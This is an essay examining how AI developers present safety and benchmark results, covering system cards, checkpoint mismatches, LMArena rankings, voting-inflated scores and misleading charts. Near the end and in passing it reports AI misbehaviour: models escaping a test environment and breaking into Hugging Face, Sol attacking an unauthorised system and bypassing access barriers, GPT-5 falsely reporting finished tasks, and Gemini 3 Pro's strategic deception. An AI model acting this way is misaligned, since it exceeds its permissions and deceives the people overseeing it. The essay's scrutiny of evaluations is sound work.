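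One commenter under the post partly defended the companies, arguing that tests of this kind don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, while real projects do. A model could therefore beat experts on a quiz and still be of limited help to a terrorist, so a company may reasonably demand very high scores before it worries. The commenter still thought Anthropic should have explained its reasoning, and couldn't see why, on this view, it would treat one of its two new models as possibly dangerous and clear the other.

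In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) took a more systematic approach, checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of details that an outside reviewer would need. They sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections before publishing. Righetti's involvement means the study isn't fully independent of the o1-preview critique, but it lists its judgements separately, so others can dispute each one.

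None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The reports varied in which other details they included. Reed and colleagues compared Google's six results with human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

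The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test with one right answer to pick per question, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's creators later gave both models a harder version that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and the creators published the harder version, which they recommended, only after the o3 report came out. Still, a reader of the report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

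Developers have a reasonable objection to announcing in advance what would change their minds. They weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed rule might force a bad decision if a test turns out to be faulty. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would point to higher risk, which the company could later revise. OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally. Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests, but does not say how it combines the results into an overall judgment.

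### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

As models improved, companies began to run out of tests that a model could fail. Models quickly saturated most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They also saturated Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on the opinions of its own staff instead.

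Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. This matters to Anthropic because such a model might make AI development too fast for anyone to check its safety. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that a model far from the threshold was expected to fail. In one, which involved making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, and Anthropic regarded 300-fold as equal to 40 hours of expert work.

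Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff on whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. In its main account of the result, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it did.

The first answers varied more. Eleven employees called it unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic contacted the last five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. According to the card, each of them either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

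Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. Mowshowitz argued that to rule out a danger, a company has to show that it is very unlikely, and that even a 10% chance is too high. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. Mowshowitz also wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded people how important it was not to answer yes. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, called the decision "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy.

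Anthropic used the survey again in a Risk Report dated February 2026 and gave METR the questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate. METR suggested saying that one person had not answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

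The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR considered the wording and the follow-up minor problems, and saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It was more concerned about the crude answer options and its own earlier finding that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

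METR also questioned whether the threshold was right. If a model did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, it would fall short of full automation, but AI progress could still speed up enormously.

Anthropic had been unusually open about the weakness of its case. It published the 11–3–2 split, called the argument "more tenuous than for any previous model", and wrote that the model was in a grey zone. It also acted with some caution. A model past the AI R&D-4 threshold needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway, so a different survey result might have changed little in practice. Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was correct.

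METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It reached that view largely on other grounds, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for "very unlikely", such as below 1%. It also advised Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, including how efficiently its models learn.

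In the Risk Report, Anthropic still treated the survey of its employees' opinions as its main evidence, but it also cited its own measurements of how quickly its models were improving.

### Gemini 3 Pro and its unnamed testers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model had reached none of the company's capability thresholds. Google said that independent specialist groups had tested the model and that their findings had informed this conclusion, but it called them only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers could not tell who they were or even how many there were. Three months earlier, the British lawmakers who accused Google of breaking its promises had asked it to name its testers.

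The report does include some of the testers' findings. One was that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection. Readers have nobody to ask what the circumstances were or whether the testers accept Google's interpretation.

Names also help readers judge how much to trust a test. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most leave out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. A group with months of access and no financial tie to Google provides better evidence than a contractor with three days. Some testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly those who work on weapons. Google could have said so and still described their qualifications and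 how long they had to test the model.

Google did name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with physical laboratory work. Righetti had found this kind of evidence missing for o1-preview. But the trial used an earlier Gemini model, and Google gave no figures from it and said only that the preliminary results provided a useful signal.

The most important missing detail is the numerical value of the warning line that Google sets below each capability threshold. Google's previous best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not, even though it scored notably higher on the Cloning Scenarios test. Google had revised its framework in the meantime and described the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be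 true, since quiz scores are a poor guide to harm. Without numbers for the old and new lines, readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old one.

Anthropic changed a similar threshold for Opus 4.6 and published both the old and new figures with the result. In a trial where experts used the model to write a procedure for reconstructing a virus, Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18 as a warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, which is above both thresholds, so readers can see that the change did not affect the result.

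### Good reasons for secrecy

Some details would be dangerous to publish. Researchers use the term "information hazard", or "infohazard", for information that could cause harm merely by becoming known. A test of the unwritten tricks for growing a virus could become a guide to growing one. Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models. A precise account of how testers got a model to perform at its best might help an attacker or a competitor do the same.

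Reed and colleagues suggest remedies for most of this. A company can publish one sample question with the pathogen's name removed. It can also show its full elicitation methods to an independent group, which states publicly whether they were sound. Anthropic adopted a form of the second remedy for its report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It removed passages that would aid misuse or reveal trade secrets from the public version, and gave the full text to an internal review team and some external reviewers.

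The survey shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR found an error that no public reader could have found, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, though it did not do so and redacted nothing. METR hopes to remove that right in future.

Security is a much weaker explanation for the other omissions. The expert score on ProtocolQA was already public when OpenAI left it out of the o1-preview card. Publishing the average expert score on the tacit-knowledge test or Google's alert threshold would not have given a terrorist any useful information.

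### Why page counts mislead

These reports vary widely in length, though length alone is a poor way to judge them. Anthropic's 2026 cards ran to more than 200 pages for Opus 4.6 and 319 for Claude Fable 5. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro had 25 pages, much longer than the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card as a web page, so it has no page count.

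Much of the difference in length comes from what each company includes. The Opus 4.6 card also covers benchmark scores, political bias and the model's welfare. The part that applies Anthropic's safety framework is 38 pages long, which is a much fairer comparison with Google's 25.

In those 38 pages, the space given to a subject has little to do with its importance. Anthropic spent about seven pages on automated research tests and about two on the survey that settled whether the model had reached the threshold. It said most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling that out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, spent a week testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, but Anthropic described this in two sentences and gave no findings. Google, in a much shorter report, gave its outside testers' findings but withheld the testers'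 names.

Counting the useful details in a report works better than counting its pages, but it can also miss whether the report explains its conclusions. Reed and colleagues looked at the best-documented tests in three reports and found at least partial information for 11 of 20 applicable items in OpenAI's report on o3, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's on Claude 4, and 5 of 19 in Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report had the highest share, but Stein-Perlman found that it showed a model matching or beating experts on most of the biology tests without explaining why the model remained below the danger threshold.

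## Test results from a version other than the one released

A developer can publish detailed, accurate test results for a version of a model that the public never uses. Customers then read scores for a different version from the one they run, usually under the same name.

The tested version can differ from the released one for several reasons. A developer saves many checkpoints during training and may start testing before training ends, so the model can change after the tests. It may tune one version for a particular purpose, such as friendly conversation. It can also use far more computing power for each answer in a test than any customer will get.

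In tests for dangerous abilities, the most important difference between the tested and released versions is which one is stronger. If a weaker version fails to break into a computer network, the released model might still succeed. Reassuring results from a stronger version apply better to the released model, as with o3 and GPT-4.1, but only for abilities. They don't show how often the released model will refuse harmful requests, because further training can make a model more careful in one respect and less careful in another.

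### o1

OpenAI released o1, the successor to o1-preview, on 5 December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI reported that o1 had scored below o1-preview on several tests.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking contests, university level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking contests, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Laboratory troubleshooting (BioLP-bench) | 36% | 33–34% |
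| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 93% | 92% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, and o1 did better than its predecessor on other tests. For instance, it scored 96% against 63% on ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias. Still, it was odd that a new flagship model solved only about half as many university-level hacking tasks as its predecessor.

Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, concluded that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways and suspected that OpenAI had reduced its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way". Roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *The o1 System Card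 Is Not About o1* and argued that, apart from the reports by outside testers, OpenAI had not published a proper system card for o1.

OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem. On page 2 of the card, it wrote that its tests "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that the released model's numbers "may vary slightly". On page 15, it described the version tested for dangerous abilities as "near-final". Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to suggest that the card contained no warning. But readers could not tell from either phrase that the released model was better than the tested one, and "slightly" is hard to reconcile with Roon's account.

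In the hacking tests, OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, but Roon said that the released o1 followed instructions better than the tested checkpoint. These statements suggest that the published scores understate the released model's hacking ability. OpenAI rated that ability Low risk, noting that o1 performed "comparably or worse" than o1-preview. The rating may well have been right, since o1-preview was also rated Low, with higher scores. The released o1 would have needed to beat o1-preview by a clear margin to deserve a higher rating, but OpenAI published no result showing whether it did.

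A near-final model and the final one can score differently enough to change a conclusion. On ProtocolQA, for example, only the final version of o1-preview reached the experts' score.

Roon defended OpenAI by arguing that it now had to write cards more often because progress was so rapid, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. Mowshowitz replied that this purpose makes it more important to test the right model. A safety test on a weaker checkpoint can miss a danger, whereas an advertisement based on one only undersells the product. OpenAI wrote in the card that its results were a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts or further training might bring out more ability; testing an outdated checkpoint lowers that bound further.

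METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI stated in the card and METR confirmed. With software adapted to the model, the checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR warned that this was not a good upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because about 70% of the failures looked spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Mowshowitz, who had assumed that METR tested the final version, found the result "rather scary". There is more reason to test the released model if an earlier checkpoint performed this well.

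The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the card was "not about o1". Roon said *some* of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI described a "final sweep" of tests before launch, and its outside testers had access to successive versions until early December. Some of the published results may therefore come from the released model, but readers can't tell which. On 11 December, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to o1 and which to o1 pro, a version that uses more computing. Two days later, he had received no substantive answer.

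OpenAI had little to gain from this confusion, which led customers like Patel to think its new product was worse than the previous one. Haste seems a better explanation than an attempt to mislead.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In Meta's case, the tested version performed better than the one people could use. On LMArena, a public ranking site, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score similar to a chess rating. On the standard chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests.

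On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the main points at the top of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported that "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put Maverick in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta said in fine print elsewhere that it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality".

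LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version tended to give longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

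The fall of thirty places may be less serious than it sounds. The Decoder noted that many models have almost the same score and that widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems such as Qwen 2.5. The ranking measures what visitors like, which only partly reflects how good a model is at a customer's work. But Meta had chosen to advertise this measure, and the two versions were far apart on it.

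Meta never hid that the high-scoring version was experimental. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that developers could now customise the open version. The Verge found no explicit LMArena rule against what Meta had done, but LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In the same statement, quoted in part by Willison (2025), LMArena promised to change its rules.

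The disclosure did little to help even Willison, who follows AI models closely. He was impressed by the second-place ranking, then told The Verge he was kicking himself "for not reading the small print". He called the score "completely worthless" to him because nobody could use the model that had earned it. The label "experimental chat version" was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean an early copy of the model on offer. Meta could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding that the download was a different version.

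In response to other complaints about Llama 4, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained the models on test questions and blamed their uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly. Improper setup might explain poor results on some websites, but not why Meta advertised the score of a version it had not released.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta's management, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is unusual evidence of intent because it comes from a senior insider.

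*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

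LMArena, now called Arena, has since closed the loophole that Meta used. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy dated 30 April, requires a company that wants a model ranked before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. Arena also treats scores from before the release as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should correct most of the chance errors in a model's favour.

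Companies may still test several variants privately. The April policy also let them choose a system prompt for a public model, so the same model could behave differently on the site and in a customer's product. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, does not include that permission.

### o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The announcement included a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours to solve. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

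When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, independently tested the model on that benchmark. The released model scored around 10% in Epoch's results, published on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

OpenAI had not lied in December, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing spent on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published that month also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's later one. The larger figure attracted the attention.

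Epoch AI could not say exactly what caused the gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and its own. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software, or a different set of problems, since OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch used 290. The choice of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's set included all 180, those 45 answers would have given the same system 15.5%, even if it had failed the other 110.

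A second benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, gives firmer evidence that the model itself had changed. It consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people. Its creators tested the December version of o3 before OpenAI's announcement, and the model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without that limit. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium.

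OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computing power as the December version had used. It also said that it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released one on the benchmark. The released model's high setting returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to score it properly. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier ones, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

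OpenAI had sensible commercial reasons for the change, since few customers would want to pay for huge amounts of computing to answer an ordinary question. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said in a livestream around the April launch that the released version was cheaper, faster and "more optimized for real-world use cases", and warned that benchmark results might differ. In December, OpenAI may not have known what the released version would look like, so it could hardly have published that version's score, but by April it could have put the new FrontierMath score beside the old one.

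The December result showed what a version of o3 could do with enough computing power. This was useful for judging how far AI had advanced, but it was a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to buy the product.

Readers had another reason to want an independent test, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. The public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement, from a footnote in the fifth revision of Epoch's paper. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement, but Epoch admitted that it could have told the mathematicians an AI company was sponsoring their work.

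Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material, and nobody has shown that it broke that promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch's test in April did not settle whether the score was accurate, because it used a different model.

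Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both o3 scores come from older versions, so neither is a precise measure of mathematical ability.

### Is naming the version enough?

Meta named the version it had tested, but its readers were still misled. A label helps only if people can learn from it how the tested version differs from the one they can use. For an advertised score, a developer can usually explain the difference in a sentence, such as "customers will not get this much computing". Publishing the released model's score as well is even better, because a customer who reads only that results "may vary" can't know whether to expect 24% or 10%.

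A developer that uses an older checkpoint to rule out a danger needs some evidence that the final model is no more capable. Labeling the results is not enough. If OpenAI had tested the December version of o3, with its extra computing, for dangerous abilities, a reassuring result would have been good evidence about the weaker model it released in April. But the o1 card gave hacking scores from a version weaker than the released model. Even if OpenAI had said so beside every score, readers would not have known how much better the released model was.

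The main objection to repeating every test after each late change is that companies would then have a reason to leave late problems alone. Developers keep improving a model until shortly before release, and some of those improvements make it safer. Some tests are also slow. For o1, six biologists worked with the model for a week, and 46 experts compared thousands of answers.

However, a developer doesn't have to repeat every test. The hacking contests ran automatically, with 12 attempts at each of just over 100 tasks. OpenAI could have rerun them on the final model and used the difference in results to judge whether the slower studies were still valid. It did something similar for o1-preview in the same card, replacing that model's earlier persuasion results with results from the released version.

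Developers should test refusals and other behaviour on the released model, with the same system prompt and filters that customers get. The prompt and filters can change after launch, as Grok 4's prompts did, so developers also need to state the test dates in the card.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 nearly meets this standard, since Anthropic states that most of the tests used the final checkpoint. The weapons exercises generally used an earlier version without safeguards. Removing the safeguards makes such a test stricter, but using an earlier checkpoint could make it more lenient if the model improved at biology in the last stage of training. To rule that out, Anthropic would need to give both versions the same biology test and publish both scores.

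## Selective comparisons, charts and demonstrations

A developer can publish accurate results from the right model but arrange them so that readers draw the wrong comparison. In most of the episodes below, the results came from the model the company named, and critics objected to what the company had shown alongside them or left out. In the dispute over Llama 4's ranking, by contrast, Meta had advertised the score of a version the public could not download.

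### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 with a table comparing it to OpenAI's GPT-4. The table listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google called its model the first to outperform human experts, whose score the exam's creators had estimated at 89.8%.

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were tested on the exam under different conditions. GPT-4 received five solved examples and gave one answer to each question. Gemini Ultra generated 32 chains of reasoning for each question, and Google's software chose an answer from them. Google labelled the two settings in the table, and its technical report gave results for both models in both settings.

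| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher under the ordinary conditions, and Gemini Ultra scored higher under Google's. The test has so many questions that neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Google could have printed 87.3% for GPT-4 and still shown its own model ahead, so comparing scores from different methods added less than one percentage point to Gemini's lead. But people who read only the table could not tell that the ranking depended on the method.

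Nobody disputed that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, and Google had some reason for using each number. Letting a model reason at length shows more of what it can do, and 86.4% was the score OpenAI itself had published for GPT-4. But this doesn't explain why Google paired the two figures when it had a matching pair in its own report. Six days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, reported 90.1% for GPT-4 using its own more elaborate prompting method, which narrowly beat Gemini.

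### How voting raises a score

The simplest way to combine many answers is to take the most common one. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. With three attempts, the most common answer is correct if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total chance of 64.8%. With 64 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

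Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time on another two-choice question, a majority vote over 64 attempts will be right about 5% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would be 50% with or without voting.

In Google's report, a plain vote over 32 chains of reasoning raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. To reach 90.0%, Google used the vote only when enough of the chains agreed, and otherwise used a single answer given without written reasoning. It chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions separate from the test.

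Voting works much better when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose the model gets the right number 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong numbers. In 64 attempts, the right number will get about 26 votes and each wrong one about six, so the right one almost always wins. The score on such questions would rise from 40% to nearly 100%, although the model had not improved.

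### Grok 3

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, after Elon Musk had billed it as the "smartest AI on Earth". Its charts included AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so this is the kind of test on which voting helps most.

Grok 3 solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) when xAI took the most common of 64 answers to each. xAI's chart showed the gain from this voting as a lighter segment on top of the bar for Grok 3's single-attempt score. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the closest rival, had no such segment because xAI had left out that model's score from 64 attempts. OpenAI employees soon objected. Grok 3 had scored lower than o3-mini-high on a single attempt, so its lead came from the voting.

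Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. OpenAI had used the same shading, but to compare its own models. Even if the reply were fair, it would show that both companies had published misleading charts, and a customer choosing between Grok 3 and o3-mini-high would still be misled. xAI could have compared only single attempts, or written "not shown" above the rival's bar.

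The chart also did not show how much computing the results required. Sixty-four attempts use roughly 64 times as much computing as one, and an ordinary chatbot user gets one answer.

Developers' results are hard to compare fairly. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 system cards and related documents, totaling about 476,000 words, and found that developers often test different things. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may give the model different tools or more time to reason, or run only some of the tasks.

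A company can also compare a new model with an unfairly low score for its older one. In a table in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser, against 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Sol's score was an "artifact" of a limit on the number of steps, which real customers would not face, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's score in the table, but only about three and a half times its score in the footnote. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the higher score, but it could just as easily have put it in the table.

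### The GPT-5 launch charts

A chart can mislead without containing any error. If one model scores 90% and another 93%, and the vertical axis starts at 89%, the second bar will be four times as tall as the first. Anyone who reads the axis can work out the true difference, but many people look only at the bars.

Some bars in the charts OpenAI showed during its GPT-5 livestream on 7 August 2025 did not match their labels. One slide showed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with reasoning and 52.8% without it, but the 52.8% part of its bar was taller than the bar for the older o3, which scored 69.1%. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, although GPT-4o scored 30.8%.

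Another slide showed how often the models deceived users, for example by falsely reporting that they had finished a coding task. It listed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter. The correct figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in its written announcement, was 16.5%.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the errors in the livestream's charts a "mega chart screwup" and pointed out that the charts in the written post were right. He later explained that one slide had accurate numbers but incorrect bars, another had incorrect numbers, and tired people had been working late to finish the livestream.

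The errors support his account. The coding chart made GPT-5 look better by drawing o3's bar too short, but the number printed on the deception chart made GPT-5 look slightly *more* deceptive than o3 when it was far less so. A company trying to mislead its audience would hardly have invented that number. The bars on the deception chart still gave roughly the right idea, so the error misled only people who relied on the printed number.

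The coding slide printed the correct numbers but drew o3's bar at the wrong height. Because a bar's height also represents a quantity, the complaint that the slide was accurate but misleading fails at the first of the five premises, that the statement is accurate. OpenAI corrected these mistakes quickly. An axis that starts at 89% would be a better example of misleading accuracy, because it can mislead without containing an error to correct.

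### The Gemini video

On the day it announced Gemini Ultra, Google released a six-minute video in which a person draws, plays games and handles objects on a table while talking to Gemini. The model appears to watch and to answer aloud immediately. When the person makes a fist, an open hand and a pair of scissors with their fingers, Gemini says they are playing rock, paper, scissors.

Google told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that it had made the video by using still images from the footage and prompting the model in text. It added the voices afterwards, so the conversation did not happen as shown. For the hand game, according to a Google post for software developers, someone gave Gemini pictures of all three gestures together, asked what it thought they were doing, and added, "Hint: it's a game." In another scene, the person shows Gemini drawings of the sun and two planets and asks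 only whether they are in the right order, but the written prompt had also told the model to consider their distance from the sun.

Google defended the video, whose YouTube description stated that the company had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Google said that the voiceover used real excerpts from the prompts. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote that the prompts and outputs were real, that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", and that the team had made it to inspire developers.

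All of this may be true, but the disclaimer covered only speed and length, while the most impressive thing in the video was that Gemini seemed to follow live action and speech without help. The developer post is strong evidence that Google was not trying to hide its method from specialists, but an ordinary viewer who read the disclaimer would have pictured the same conversation with longer pauses. Removing the hint from the hand game also made the task look harder than it was. Recognising a game from three pictures and a clue is a real ability, but it is not the one a developer needs for an app that watches live video.

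One more sentence on the screen would have prevented the misunderstanding. When Google demonstrated a prototype assistant in May 2024, it told viewers that it had filmed each part in a single take, in real time. OpenAI stated that its clips of Astra operating a computer were edited excerpts and that the times it quoted were those of the full runs, but it put this in a footnote that viewers could miss.

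### "The world's most intelligent and aligned model"

To justify a superlative, a company needs results for its rivals as well as its own product. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and the phrase reached the headline of an Engadget story by Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, the same day. (An aligned model is one that does what its developers and users intend. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this.)

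The claim about intelligence is arguable. In the table under its launch post, OpenAI gave capability scores for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 16 benchmarks, and Astra led on 14. One exception was the Intelligence Index, in which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra scored 61.2, which also put Astra behind two other Claude models. Critics mostly did not dispute this half of the slogan.

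OpenAI had much less evidence for "most aligned". Only one of the six alignment results in its table includes another company's models, and none includes a Google model. That one test involves using a computer without causing harm, such as leaking data. Astra went wrong in 2.4% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%. OpenAI ran all the models with the same kind of simple software and without its own extra protections, but acknowledged that some differences between the companies' tools remained. This is reasonable evidence that Astra was more careful than three Claude models at one kind of work, on a test that OpenAI had designed.

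#### The test behind the 0%

The most striking alignment figure in the post came from a test that included no competitors' models. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems in the hacking benchmark those models had been working on. To solve each problem, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack.

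OpenAI reported in the post that Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. OpenAI explains in the system card that the test ran without these safeguards, so Astra did not have protection that Sol lacked, though the post's wording could raise that suspicion. The card also includes a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum effort, which would have made Astra look better by comparison. None of the critics discussed here disputed either model's result.

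The card's other tests give a broader comparison.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted system, at maximum effort | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
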